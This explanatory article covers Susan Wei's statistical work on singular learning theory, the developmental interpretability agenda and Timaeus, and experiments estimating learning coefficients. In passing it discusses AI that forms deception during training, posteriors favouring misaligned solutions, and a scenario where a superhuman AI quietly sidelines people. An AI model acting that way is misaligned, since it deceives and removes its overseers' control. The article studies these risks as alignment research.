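# Susan Wei and the developmental interpretability agenda

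## What did Susan Wei's statistical work say about neural networks before 2023?

Susan Wei is a statistician at Monash University in Melbourne who works on Bayesian methods for neural networks. She co-wrote several of the papers behind developmental interpretability, an AI safety agenda from 2023 that studies a network's internal structure by looking at how it forms during training. Her CV lists a doctorate in statistics from the University of North Carolina (2014), a post in biostatistics at the University of Minnesota, and early papers on survival models and blood glucose control. She turned to deep learning after joining the University of Melbourne in 2018.

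Wei's main contribution before 2023 is one paper, released as a preprint and later published in a journal. In *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) urged deep learning researchers to take up singular learning theory (SLT), Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning for models in which many parameter settings can give the same predictions. The mathematician Daniel Murfet is listed first on the preprint, while Wei is listed first on the journal version (Wei, Murfet and colleagues, 2022) and is its corresponding author. The paper's general theorems are mostly Watanabe's, but it adds two small experiments and an argument about what the theorems mean for neural networks.

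### Regular and singular models

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions indexed by parameters w. Its Fisher information matrix measures how sensitive its predictions are to small changes in the parameters. Watanabe calls a model regular if this matrix is positive definite everywhere and different parameters always give different distributions. Any other model is singular. Much of textbook statistics assumes regularity.

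Neural networks are not regular statistical models. A hidden unit with ReLU activation contributes q·max(0, wx) to the output, and multiplying w by any positive number while dividing q by the same number leaves that product unchanged. A curve of parameters therefore gives identical predictions, and the Fisher matrix has a zero eigenvalue along it. Murfet and colleagues prove that a ReLU network's Fisher matrix is degenerate at every weight vector with at least one nonzero weight or bias at a hidden unit.

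### Counting parameters by volume

A model's parameter count d overstates its complexity when some parameters are redundant. SLT instead measures complexity by the learning coefficient λ, also called the real log canonical threshold (RLCT). As ε approaches zero, the volume V(ε) of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks like ε^λ, up to a logarithmic factor.

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023), a later paper with Wei as senior author, gives two examples. For the loss w₁² + w₂², the region where the loss is below ε is a disc of area πε, so λ = 1, half the number of parameters, as in every regular model. For w₁²w₂⁴, the area near the origin shrinks roughly as ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. Halving ε halves the disc's area but reduces the second area by only about 16%. In terms of information, λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify a parameter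 each time one halves an already small error.

In a simple intermediate case, the loss is quadratic in d′ directions and flat in all the others. Then λ = d′/2, and d′ is the number of parameters that affect the loss. In general, 2λ need not be a whole number, as the second example shows.

The formal definition of λ uses the function ζ(z) = ∫K(w)^z φ(w) dw, where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the model (a measure of how far apart they are) and φ is the prior. The largest pole of ζ is at −λ. For example, if K = w², the integral of w^(2z) near zero first diverges at z = −1/2, so λ = 1/2. In general, λ depends on both the true distribution and the model, but in regular models it doesn't depend on the true distribution.

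The coefficient matters because of a formula for the free energy, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model, averaged over its prior, gives to the data. For n data points, to leading order, Watanabe's result is

free energy ≈ nL + λ log n,

where L is the loss per data point at the best parameters. The widely used Bayesian information criterion (BIC) has the same form with d/2 in place of λ. For a network with a million weights and 50,000 examples, the BIC penalty comes to about 5.4 million, so a statistician who trusted it would hardly ever choose a large network. Murfet and colleagues call this argument a "serious mathematical error", since the derivation of the BIC holds only for regular models. With λ far below d/2, a huge network can still have a low free energy.

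### Why curvature is the wrong measure

The derivation of the BIC uses the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior (the distribution over parameters given the data) with a Gaussian whose width comes from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The resulting formula contains the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant. That determinant is zero at every true parameter of a nontrivial ReLU network, so the logarithm is undefined and the formula fails.

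A popular idea in deep learning has the same problem. Many researchers have linked good generalisation to "flat" minima and measured flatness by the Hessian's eigenvalues. Murfet and colleagues work this through for the simple case above, with curvatures c₁, …, c_d′ in the directions that matter. If one compares the low-loss volume at tolerance t with the standard volume t^(d/2), the negative logarithm of the ratio is, up to a constant,

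((d − d′)/2) log t + ½ Σ log cᵢ.

In a regular model, d′ = d, so the first term vanishes and the curvatures measure something intrinsic. In a singular model, the first term depends on the tolerance and outgrows the second as t goes to zero, so the number of flat directions matters more than how gently the others curve.

Free energy also determines the accuracy of Bayesian prediction. A Bayesian prediction averages over the whole posterior, and its error is the divergence between the true distribution and that average. Adding a data point raises the expected free energy by the point's entropy plus this error. Without the entropy, the increase is λ log(n + 1) − λ log n, so the error is about λ/n. Predicting with a single best-fitting parameter setting gives an error of C/n. In regular models C and λ both equal d/2, but in singular models C is generally larger than λ. These results assume that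 some parameter setting reproduces the true distribution exactly. Also, nobody can compute the full Bayesian average for a large network.

### The two experiments

The first experiment tested whether even a crude version of Bayesian averaging beats a point estimate. The team trained small networks on simulated data with three inputs and three outputs, froze the early layers, and sampled from the posterior over the last layer or the last two (18 parameters). They compared the result with the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the single most probable setting, and with Laplace approximations. Each result is an average over 30 simulated datasets. The table gives the slope of the prediction error against 1/n, so lower is better.

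| Frozen hidden layers, type of final block | MAP | Sampling, last two layers | Sampling, last layer | Laplace, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, linear | 10.7 | 9.7 | 6.4 | 2,155 |
| 5, linear | 1.44 | 1.29 | 1.30 | 2,039 |
| 1, ReLU | 5.3 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 1,121 |
| 5, ReLU | 1.98 | 0.84 | 1.47 | 1,416 |

Sampling beats the point estimate in all four rows, though not by much in the second. In the journal version, Wei and colleagues suggest that the gap narrows in the deeper networks because inference over the last layers is not the full Bayesian average. The Laplace column is weaker evidence than it looks. With everything else frozen, the output is linear in the last layer's weights, so with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior the exact posterior is Gaussian. A Laplace approximation should do well there, and the team had expected it to be sound, so slopes above 1,000 point to a numerical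 problem more than to singularity. Over the last two layers, where the theory does predict trouble, the slope was infinite.

The second experiment tested the claim that simpler targets give a lower λ. The model was a ReLU network with two inputs, five hidden units and 21 parameters. The targets were networks of the same kind that used three, four or five of those units, arranged symmetrically. From 1,000 data points per training set, the team estimated λ by sampling the posterior at five temperatures and measuring how fast the average loss rose. The estimates were 0.53, 0.54 and 0.56. A regular model would have 10.5. (The journal version prints 10.75, evidently a slip, since half of 21 is 10.5.)

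The estimates rise with the complexity of the target, and a smooth variant of the network gave almost the same numbers, but the evidence for a trend is weak. The total rise is 0.03, the standard deviations are as high as 0.027, and the journal version gives the number of training sets as three.

The size of the estimates is a bigger worry. When the target uses all five units, the set of true parameters is a smooth surface of dimension 5, one for each unit's rescaling. If the loss is quadratic in the other 16 directions, λ is 8, but the estimate is less than a tenth of that. Murfet and colleagues conclude that the loss is not quadratic near the true parameters, and the journal version keeps this interpretation.

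The estimate of λ near 0.5 is probably mistaken. In the five-unit target, each unit creases the function along a different line across the input square. Changing a unit's two weights and its bias alters the output in three independent ways, and the constant term adds one more. The loss therefore rises quadratically in 16 independent directions, so λ should be 8. A model with one effective parameter would give a value near 0.5. This could happen if most of the posterior samples were networks whose hidden units stayed inactive on the data, so that only the constant term counted. A prior with a standard deviation of 50 on every weight makes that plausible. The general theory does not depend on this experiment, but the claim about simple targets in real networks loses most of its empirical support. The best-known criticism of SLT later addressed a point close to that claim.

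### Does the theory explain generalisation?

Joar Skalse, who had himself worked on why neural networks generalise, argued in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) that SLT does not explain it. He describes the puzzle as why networks find good functions from limited data when they could express many bad ones that fit equally well. The answer has to be some bias towards simple functions. SLT shows that the posterior concentrates where λ is low, but nothing in the mathematics ties a low λ to a simple function.

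Skalse's example was a 15-parameter model of fourth-degree polynomials, built so that, by his account, x⁴ would have a lower λ than simpler functions that fit the same data. Commenters doubted that his polynomial had this property. Lau, Wei and colleagues give a cleaner example in an appendix written partly in response to Skalse. Their model has one parameter, f = w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂, where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The loss is quadratic near w = 1, where λ = 1/2, and grows like w¹⁶ near w = 0, where λ = 1/16. Bayesian learning therefore favours the lookup table. They agree with Skalse that a bias towards low λ cannot by itself explain why networks learn simple functions, although they suspect that low λ and simplicity go together in real networks.

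In the comments under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Murfet separates two questions. The first is how a model with far too many parameters can generalise at all, when the BIC suggests it should not. Murfet thinks SLT comes close to settling this. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise on the data people care about. He calls the existing results "far from resolving" this question, and grants that some popular accounts of SLT had let readers believe otherwise. Skalse answered that this was exactly his criticism.

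Skalse also charged that SLT abstracts away from the prior and from the map between parameters and functions. Patrick Foré of the University of Amsterdam objected that the theory takes both into account, because λ depends on them. Foré is right about how λ is defined, but a weaker form of Skalse's point still holds, because a theorem that applies to any such map gives no reason why a neural network's map should be favourable.

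Skalse also found results about infinite data uninteresting because classical theory already covers that case. Murfet replied that whether the formulas hold at realistic sample sizes is an empirical question. A later essay, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, argues that in high-dimensional networks the formulas' errors at finite sample sizes could be enormous, perhaps exponential in the number of parameters.

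The criticism affects the 2020 paper only to a limited extent. The paper's closing claim, that singularities are necessary if networks with very many parameters are to generalise well, falls under Murfet's first question. Skalse expected SLT to help with sudden changes during training, and Murfet agreed, writing that he saw its value there rather than in explaining generalisation.

### What the paper left open

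Murfet and colleagues list three open problems. One is that the standard theorems assume the model can exactly reproduce the distribution the data come from, which is almost never true of real data. They speculate that the power laws in language model training, by which loss falls smoothly as data and model size grow, may be a sign of new phenomena that arise when this assumption fails.

Estimating λ was the practical obstacle. In 2020, exact values were known only for small networks, and the sampling methods that work on those networks do not scale to larger ones. In 2023, Lau and colleagues published an estimator that runs on networks with up to 100 million parameters.

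The remaining and most basic problem is that all the results above describe a Bayesian posterior, whereas engineers train networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes small steps that lower the loss on random batches of data. The 2020 paper could only cite work suggesting that SGD, run long enough, samples from something like the posterior. Even Skalse, the critic, considers the two similar enough in practice, while Murfet sees a larger gap.

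Larsson (2026) offers a possible mechanism in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*. He studies a continuous-time model of SGD with equal noise in all directions and a very small learning rate, started at a point of zero loss. The loss w₁²w₂⁴ is zero on both axes, and away from the origin λ is 1/2 on the axis w₁ = 0 and 1/4 on the axis w₂ = 0. In his heuristic calculation, a particle that starts on the first axis wanders until it hits the origin, then stays on the second axis permanently. In general, the motion appears to go towards ever lower λ, with a pull that grows without limit near the more singular regions.

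That is the direction SLT needs, but Larsson only derives a candidate for the limiting motion and does not prove that the process converges to it. His method does not extend directly to the noise in real SGD, which is not equal in all directions. It also requires an analytic loss, which rules out ReLU networks. Finally, it concerns the loss on one fixed dataset, while Watanabe's theorems concern the average loss over the data distribution.

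## What part did Wei play in the agenda and in Timaeus, and what are her own aims?

Wei contributed to the science behind the developmental interpretability agenda, but she did not write the agenda and is not a founder of Timaeus, the organisation that pursues it. She had worked on SLT with Murfet since about 2020, and she co-wrote the papers that gave the agenda its main measuring tool and its first worked example. Her own profiles and interviews describe her as a statistician who wants to understand why deep learning works, and they don't mention AI risk.

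### How the agenda began

Murfet, an algebraic geometer by training, described his and Wei's early work on SLT in an interview with Daniel Filan (2024), *31 - Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. Few people outside Watanabe's circle worked on SLT when the two first looked at it, and they wanted to know whether the learning coefficient could be estimated in large models. Murfet was "extremely pessimistic". Wei and Edmund Lau, a PhD student she and Murfet co-supervised, decided to try stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which takes noisy gradient steps to sample roughly from the posterior. The method worked better than Murfet had expected, and the agenda's experiments depend on it.

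The interest in alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, came from Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a doctoral student in London, who asked Murfet what SLT could say about it. Murfet at first answered that he didn't think the theory was useful there, but he reconsidered after reading more about the problem, and because he expected AI systems to keep improving with scale. By the middle of 2023 he had sketched an analogy with developmental biology, in which the phase transitions of Bayesian learning would show how structure forms inside a network. Gietelink Oldenziel, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and some of Murfet's students developed the idea further. Murfet does not mention Wei in this part of his account.

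The two communities met at a summit in Berkeley for two weeks from 19 June 2023. *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023* (Lin, 2023) announced a week of tutorials, including an outline of the research agenda, followed by a week of research talks. The organisers advertised Wei as a speaker alongside Murfet, Lin, Gietelink Oldenziel and Hoogland. Her CV lists no talk there, so it is unclear whether she spoke, or on what subject. It does list an introduction to SLT and its uses in deep learning, which she gave at Peking University the month before.

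### What the agenda claimed

Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel, Murfet and van Wingerden set out the agenda in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 12 July 2023. Wei was neither an author nor one of the three people they thanked for reviewing drafts.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability usually take a trained network and look for circuits, groups of weights that carry out an identifiable computation. Hoogland and colleagues proposed to follow structure as it forms, one phase transition at a time. One of their main examples was the induction head, a part of a language model that detects a repeated sequence and predicts that it will continue as before. Earlier work had linked the formation of these heads to a sudden change during training.

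Their working hypothesis was that enough structure, though not all, forms this way to make transitions "a valid organizing principle for interpretability". They also expected transitions to be easy to find, since measurable quantities such as the learning coefficient should change sharply there. They hoped that different networks would go through similar transitions, much as different mice grow the same organs.

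A bolder conjecture was that most of the sudden changes researchers report during training are phase transitions in SLT's sense, which are sudden changes in the posterior. With little data, the posterior may favour a simple solution with a fairly high loss. As data accumulate, the loss counts for more, and the posterior can jump to a more complex and more accurate solution. A training run, by contrast, is a single path through the parameters. Hoogland and colleagues admit that physics has no meaningful notion of a phase transition for one particle. They argue that the two kinds of change are nevertheless related, because both depend on the geometry of the same loss.

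Murfet suggested a way to test this in the comments under the announcement of Timaeus. Suppose training moves from the neighbourhood of one critical point, where the gradient of the loss is zero, to that of another with a lower loss. If the local learning coefficient (LLC) is higher at the later point, the posterior should also move from the first point to the second as data accumulate, so a Bayesian transition exists as well. If the later point has both a lower loss and a lower LLC, no such transition is expected. Murfet thought this was the only real obstacle to a Bayesian transition when the sample is large enough. The test is practical because it only requires comparing two estimates. But passing it shows only that a matching Bayesian transition is possible, and the change during training may still have had another cause. Murfet wrote that Bayesian transitions were not yet established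 outside toy networks, though he was reasonably confident they existed.

Detecting transitions was meant to improve safety by showing evaluators when and where to look. Ideally, developers would get enough warning to stop training, or intervene, before a dangerous capability such as deception took hold. When a commenter asked whether the tools could give such warning, Murfet replied that the learning coefficient had so far seemed to change before training and test performance did, but he didn't know whether it changed early enough.

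John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought the post understated its case. He argued that people can extrapolate between transitions, when a network changes slowly, but that extrapolation fails at the transitions themselves. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of alignment, called the agenda one of the most interesting in the field but doubted that phase transitions should be central to it. She would have made generalisation central instead, since alignment methods have to keep working in circumstances that the training data did not cover.

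### Four ways to fail, and a plan

Hoogland and colleagues listed four ways in which the agenda could fail:

- Too infrequent: only a few large structures form in transitions, and networks acquire nearly everything else gradually.
- Too frequent: some part of the network is almost always in transition, so looking for transitions does not narrow the search.
- Too large: many transitions involve most of the network, and each one means interpreting the whole model again.
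- Too isolated: important structures do form in transitions, but nobody can fit them together into an account of the finished network.

They offered some evidence that transitions would not be too large. Other researchers had trained models to excellent performance while letting the weights move in only a small number of directions. This is weaker support than it seems, because a single direction can involve every weight. The success of pruning, in which engineers delete many weights with little loss of performance, is more relevant.

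Murfet later described a further possibility, that training might contain a few big transitions that are easy to see without any new theory, while the ones that matter for alignment are so small that finding them takes a great deal of computing power. In the interview with Filan, he explained why transitions might be hard to see in large models. Such a model learns many things at once, so the overall loss can keep falling while one structure is stuck on a plateau, because the model may be steadily memorising something else, such as the names of US presidents. He concluded that any transitions in large models are probably confined to some of the weights or some of the data, and said it was still unclear whether the idea applied to very large models.

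The team planned to spend six months testing the basic idea. They would finish analysing a small network called the toy model of superposition, do the same for induction heads, and then build a library of examples ranging from vision to code. For each network they would detect transitions, save a copy of the weights at each one, and sort the weights by their role in the change. They would then interpret the saved copies and compare them with the structures in the finished network. By the end of the six months they expected to know whether the agenda "has legs". They would work on new, finer measuring tools afterwards.

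### Timaeus

Timaeus launched on 22 October 2023 as a remote research organisation. Its core team was Hoogland as executive director, van Wingerden for operations and finances, and Gietelink Oldenziel for strategy and outreach. A $142,000 grant through the funding platform Manifund paid for the work. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who also advised the group, was one of the grant's lead funders.

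The announcement credited Murfet with establishing the agenda. It listed Wei as one of nine "friends and collaborators", above a note that inclusion did not imply endorsement of Timaeus's views. She was therefore an outside academic who worked with Timaeus, and the list is no evidence that she shared its beliefs about AI.

The first progress report from Timaeus, in February 2024, listed four papers, three of them co-authored by Wei. One of hers introduced the LLC estimator and another analysed the toy model of superposition. According to the report, these two were mostly or entirely complete before Timaeus existed. The third, a study of small transformers with Hoogland as first author, is the clearest case of joint work between Wei and Timaeus staff.

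The same report declared the agenda's basic premises validated, but it also revised them. The changes the team had found in transformers were not necessarily fast in terms of training steps, so the team began to call them developmental stages. Researchers can still organise interpretability around these stages if the LLC marks where each one begins and ends. However, Wentworth's argument for the safety value of transitions is somewhat weaker, because it relied on their being sudden. A slow change gives observers more time if they can detect it.

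### The 2025 position paper

Wei's closest public association with an argument about AI safety is *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), a paper she co-wrote with seven other people. It argues that alignment requires understanding how training data shape a network's internal structure and how that structure determines its behaviour in new situations.

They start from the fact that two networks can do equally well on the training data while computing their answers in different ways. Such networks may behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, so testing alone gives limited assurance. Most current alignment methods, including fine-tuning on chosen examples and training on human preferences, work by changing the training data, so developers have only indirect control over what forms inside the network.

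SLT supplies a reason why this might go wrong even with perfect data. Take a simple, misaligned solution u and a complex, aligned solution v, where v has the lower loss L and the higher LLC λ. By the free energy formula, and ignoring smaller terms, the posterior prefers the misaligned solution as long as

n / log n < (λᵥ − λᵤ) / (Lᵤ − Lᵥ).

If the simple solution has a loss 0.01 higher per data point and an LLC 10 lower, it wins until there are about 9,100 data points. With unlimited data, the aligned solution always wins.

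Taken at face value, the formula suggests that the problem remains even with the enormous datasets used to train modern language models. With ten trillion data points and a difference of one million in the LLC, the simple solution still has the higher posterior probability if its loss is worse by less than about 0.000003 per data point. Misbehaving only in rare situations could easily raise a model's loss by less than that. But nobody knows whether the formula is accurate at that scale, or whether ordinary training favors the same solutions as the posterior.

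A further weakness is that the mathematics does not imply that the misaligned solution is simpler. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give reasons to expect it to be, chiefly that human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, while a shortcut could satisfy most of the training data. But their main evidence from real training runs points the other way. Carroll and colleagues studied transformers that learn to solve regression problems from examples in their input. Training first approached a solution that generalises, with the lower estimated LLC, and only later settled on one that memorises, so the simpler solution was the more desirable one. A low λ also does not guarantee simplicity in the ordinary sense, as the lookup-table example by Lau, Wei and colleagues showed.

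Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also answer two objections. The first is that trial and error will be enough. They reply that engineers built steam engines without much theory, but needed thermodynamics to keep them safe once pressures and temperatures became extreme. The comparison is a fair argument for theory in general, but it gives no reason to think that SLT is the right theory. The second objection is that a deep understanding is out of reach. They reply that researchers have already found interpretable structure in large language models, but concede that the degree of understanding needed for safety may still be unattainable.

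It is hard to tell how much of this is Wei's own view. She is fourth of the eight authors. The first three share equal credit, and Murfet is the corresponding author. She put her name to the conclusion that alignment needs this kind of science. The paper also states that it presumes, without arguing the point, that its readers regard alignment and safety as critical. How strongly she holds that premise, and which passages she wrote, cannot be inferred from her authorship. Some of the arguments have other known advocates. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, made the steam-engine comparison in his own name, and the paper credits Murfet with a scenario in which a superhuman AI learns that people make poor decisions and quietly sidelines them.

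### Wei's own aims

Wei has described her goals most directly in short interviews for mathematical audiences. In *Meet the Speaker*, a 2021 interview with the Australian Mathematical Sciences Institute (AMSI), she said she hoped to contribute "theoretical understanding towards the unreasonable effectiveness of deep learning". In her University of Melbourne staff profile, *Susan Wei*, she describes herself as a statistician "who grapples with understanding and quantifying uncertainty". On her website, she lists her interests as statistics, deep learning and SLT, and mentions having been a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind in Sydney. Neither these pages nor her CV contain a statement about AI risk.

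She does discuss one social question, fairness. An Australian Research Council grant funded her work on fair machine learning, which ran from March 2020 to December 2025 according to her Monash University profile. She told AMSI that she was studying how to handle training data that are a badly biased sample, with possible uses in lending and admissions. This work is not directly connected to developmental interpretability.

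Much of her other research concerns Bayesian methods, and some of it uses SLT for purposes unrelated to safety. A 2024 paper with Lau applies the theory to variational inference, in which a statistician approximates an intractable posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. The usual family is Gaussian, which fits the posterior of a singular model poorly. Resolution of singularities, a technique from algebraic geometry, changes the coordinates so that the loss near a singular point becomes a product of powers, like w₁²w₂⁴ in the earlier example. The posterior then has a known form, which can guide the choice of a better family.

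She has also used free energy as a criterion for choosing which pretrained model to fine-tune on a new task. Here the free energy is low when many parameter settings close to the pretrained ones do well on the task. The agenda uses the same quantity to explain phase transitions.

Her recent talks have moved further from the agenda. Her *Recent & Upcoming Talks* lists several on degeneracy and on the toy model of superposition up to May 2025. The next five, from June 2025 to April 2026, all treat pretrained transformers as Bayesian predictors. One of them is about TabPFN, a transformer that takes the labelled rows of a new table as input and predicts the missing labels without further training. Wei's talk offered a framework for decomposing TabPFN's uncertainty. In general, such a decomposition separates the uncertainty that more data would remove from the noise that would remain, which matters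 to anyone deciding whether to collect more data or trust the prediction as it stands.

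## Can the theory detect phase transitions in a small model?

The theory can partly detect phase transitions in one small network whose solutions are known. The posterior moves from one kind of solution to another at very roughly the amount of data that the free energy formula predicts. When SGD drops from one plateau of the loss to a lower one, the estimated LLC rises. But the link between the changes in the posterior and the changes during SGD is still a conjecture.

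### How the estimator works

Lau and colleagues define the LLC by applying the earlier definition of the learning coefficient, based on the volume of low-loss parameters, inside a small ball around a local minimum w*. A smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves the LLC unchanged but can change flatness measured by the Hessian.

Nobody can measure that volume directly in a large network, so the estimator, first posted in August 2023, relies on sampling:

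1. Start at the trained parameters w* and record their average loss L(w*) on the n training examples.
2. Take a small step with three parts: a move down the gradient of the loss, a pull back towards w*, and random noise. With step size η and pull strength γ, the step is (η/2)[−nβ∇L(w) + γ(w* − w)] plus Gaussian noise of variance η, where β = 1/log n.
3. Repeat thousands of times, computing each gradient on a random batch of data. Discard the early steps, before the loss has levelled off, and average the loss over the rest.
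4. Multiply the average rise in loss by nβ. The estimate is λ̂ = nβ(average L − L(w*)).

The last step works because the sampler visits a point with excess loss e with probability proportional to exp(−nβe). If the volume of points with excess loss below e grows as e^λ, the average excess loss is λ/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives λ. With λ = 7 and 1,000 examples, the average excess loss is 0.048. The value of β comes from Watanabe, who proved that the average of nL at that value equals the free energy to leading order.

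The definition uses a ball with a hard edge, which the estimator replaces with the pull towards w*. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the two give the same coefficient under suitable conditions on γ, but they have not proved this or worked out the conditions.

### How far to trust the estimates

The LLC can rarely be calculated exactly, because doing so requires resolving the singularities of the loss. Deep linear networks, which have many layers but no nonlinearity, are an exception because Aoyagi derived a formula for them in 2024. Lau and colleagues randomly generated 545 of these networks, with between about a thousand and 100 million parameters. Their LLC estimates closely matched the theoretical values at every scale. The estimates were also accurate when the sampler started from parameters that SGD had found.

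This is good evidence that the method can work at scale, but the test conditions were favourable. A linear network only computes a matrix product, and the data contained almost no noise. The team also chose the sampler's settings separately for each size of network, and some runs failed because the sampler diverged.

The estimate depends heavily on the sampler's settings. If the step size is too small, the sampler doesn't spread out and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors inflate the estimate or make it diverge. A weak pull lets the sampler move into a region with a lower loss than w*, which can make the estimate negative, while a strong pull masks the shape of the loss. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports that estimates for a single trained model varied by orders of magnitude when only the pull strength γ and the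 step size changed.

Absolute values therefore mean little outside linear networks, and comparisons need identical settings. Lau and colleagues compare estimates in this way for ResNet18, an image classifier. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each gave lower LLCs and better test accuracy, even where the training loss had fallen to zero and could not be used to tell the runs apart. *From Global to Local* (2025) uses deep linear networks as a benchmark because there is no general proof that samplers of this kind converge on neural networks.

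It is also unclear which degeneracy the estimator measures in a realistic network. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that a tiny mismatch between model and data can remove exact degeneracy, so most of the apparent simplicity would disappear with unlimited data. The estimator works at a finite scale and may not detect such a small mismatch. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) gives this idea some support with a theorem about two samplers given the same random noise, one using the real data distribution and the other a simplified version. If the two distributions give nearly the same gradients, the samplers stay close with high probability. In that case the estimate describes the coarse structure the network has learned. It is a different quantity from the limit in Watanabe's theorem, though arguably a more useful one.

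### Six features in two dimensions

In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues introduced the toy model of superposition, a network that has to store more features than it has dimensions. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023), with Wei and Murfet as last two authors, studies a version with six features and two hidden dimensions. Each input has one active feature with a value between 0 and 1, and the network must reproduce the input after compressing it to two dimensions.

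The network computes ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W has two rows and six columns. Each column represents one feature as an arrow in the plane. When feature i has the value μ, the output for feature j is max(0, μWᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ). Two arrows more than a right angle apart do not interfere, because their dot product is negative and the ReLU cuts it to zero. A negative bias also suppresses small overlaps between closer arrows.

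Chen and colleagues proved that certain regular polygons are critical points of the loss. In the 5-gon, five arrows of equal length point in evenly spaced directions, and the network does not represent the sixth feature. The 6-gon represents all six features, but its arrows are closer together. The 5-gon has a loss of 0.06874, of which the missing feature accounts for 0.056. The 6-gon has a loss of 0.04819, all of it from imperfect reconstruction.

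Here the LLC is half the number of directions in which the loss changes. The network has 18 parameters, twelve in W and six biases. Rotating the 6-gon doesn't change the loss, which leaves 17 directions and λ = 8.5. In the 5-gon, the unused arrow and its bias can also move without affecting the output. This removes three more directions, so λ = 7.

### The move from five to six

The free energy formula also applies to separate regions of parameter space. For a region α, it gives

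F_α ≈ nL_α + λ_α log n + c_α,

where c_α collects the terms that hardly change with n. The posterior probability of the region is proportional to exp(−F_α). By the trade-off described earlier, the simpler 5-gon wins at first and the more accurate 6-gon later. The two regions are level when

n(L₅ − L₆) = (λ₆ − λ₅) log n + (c₆ − c₅).

Without the constants, this becomes n/log n = 1.5/0.02055 ≈ 73, so n is about 445. Chen and colleagues predict about 600 because they keep one constant, the contribution of the prior. Their Gaussian prior penalises weights by half their squared length, which is 6.38 for the 6-gon and at least 3.62 for the 5-gon. The difference of 2.75 delays the move until n = 601.

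To check this, they sampled the posterior for ten datasets at each sample size and sorted the samples by the shape their arrows formed. 6-gons became more common than 5-gons between 600 and 700 data points. Murfet has cited the study as a sign that the formula works surprisingly well at small n.

The agreement is less exact than it looks. The likelihood in the paper is proportional to exp(−½‖x − f‖²), so the loss in the free energy should be half the squared error. The values 0.06874 and 0.04819 are full squared errors. Restoring the factor of ½ roughly doubles the predicted sample size:

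| Terms included | Full squared error | Half squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Loss and λ only | 445 | 1,010 |
| Loss, λ and prior | 601 | 1,317 |

If the sampler used the likelihood as printed, the prediction is about twice the observed value, but if the code also left out the ½, the two still match.

Either way, the prior is only one of the constants. For polygons like these, where the loss is quadratic in the directions that matter, the integral over each region adds a term −λ log 2π and another that depends on curvature. The first differs by −2.76 between the two polygons, almost exactly cancelling the prior's 2.75. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the constants are poorly understood. The experiment is good evidence that the posterior switches from the 5-gon to the 6-gon as data accumulate, but weak evidence that the formula can predict exactly when this happens.

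The switch is also fairly gradual in a model this small. With the paper's numbers, the odds in favour of the 6-gon grow by a factor of e for every 55 extra data points, so its share against the 5-gon rises from 10% to 90% over roughly 240 points.

### What happened during training

Chen and colleagues then trained the same model by SGD on 1,000 data points. They started each run close to a 4-gon, a poor solution with four arrows, so that it would pass through several critical points. About a quarter of the 30 random seeds produced a transition. In those runs the loss dropped from one plateau to another, and the estimated LLC jumped at each drop. A second set of 400 runs started from samples of the posterior at n = 100 and had plateaus at the losses of the known critical points. In general, lower plateaus had higher estimated LLCs.

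The team proposed from these results that whenever training moves from one critical point to another, there is a Bayesian phase transition between the same two regions. They called this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. The converse need not hold, because the posterior can move between regions that SGD cannot easily cross, for instance when a high loss barrier separates them.

Chen and colleagues list eight distinct transitions during training. The estimated LLC rose in all of them, as the hypothesis requires. When they compared free energies with the constants included, six appeared to have a Bayesian antecedent. The results for the other two were inconclusive, because the predicted transitions occur at such small n that slight errors in λ or the constants could remove them.

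The evidence for transitions in the posterior hardly overlaps with the evidence for transitions in training. The clearest transition in the posterior is from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, but SGD never made it. Only one of the eight training transitions has exact values of λ at both ends, and it goes from the 5-gon to a variant that outputs a constant 1/12, the average value, for the sixth feature. The variant has λ = 8.5 and a loss of 0.0618, so by the paper's formula it overtakes the 5-gon at about 1,600 data points. By then the 6-gon has taken over, and the 5-gon's share of the posterior is below one in a hundred million. Although the posterior as a whole does not change, Chen and colleagues count this as a transition because two regions swap places in the ranking.

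At some highly degenerate points the LLC estimates were negative, which is impossible for a true LLC. The team could correct this by adjusting the step size, but only once they knew how degenerate the point was, so they kept one setting throughout each run. The estimates still ranked the solutions correctly. The sampler can also stray from the solution being measured, because the typical rise of 0.048 for λ = 7 is larger than the gap of 0.035 between the 5-gon and the plateau before it. In this model, the estimates are better used to rank solutions than to measure their LLCs.

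### Is an S-shaped curve a phase transition?

A commenter on Timaeus's announcement objected that many researchers call any S-shaped loss curve a phase transition. In physics, the term implies that a different state now minimises some energy. The commenter thought that attention heads resembling induction heads probably form for another reason. If a mechanism has several parts that are useful only together, learning starts slowly, speeds up as the parts improve together, and levels off when they are finished. For example, if the output is a product ab, the gradient for a is proportional to b and vice versa, so both grow slowly while they are small.

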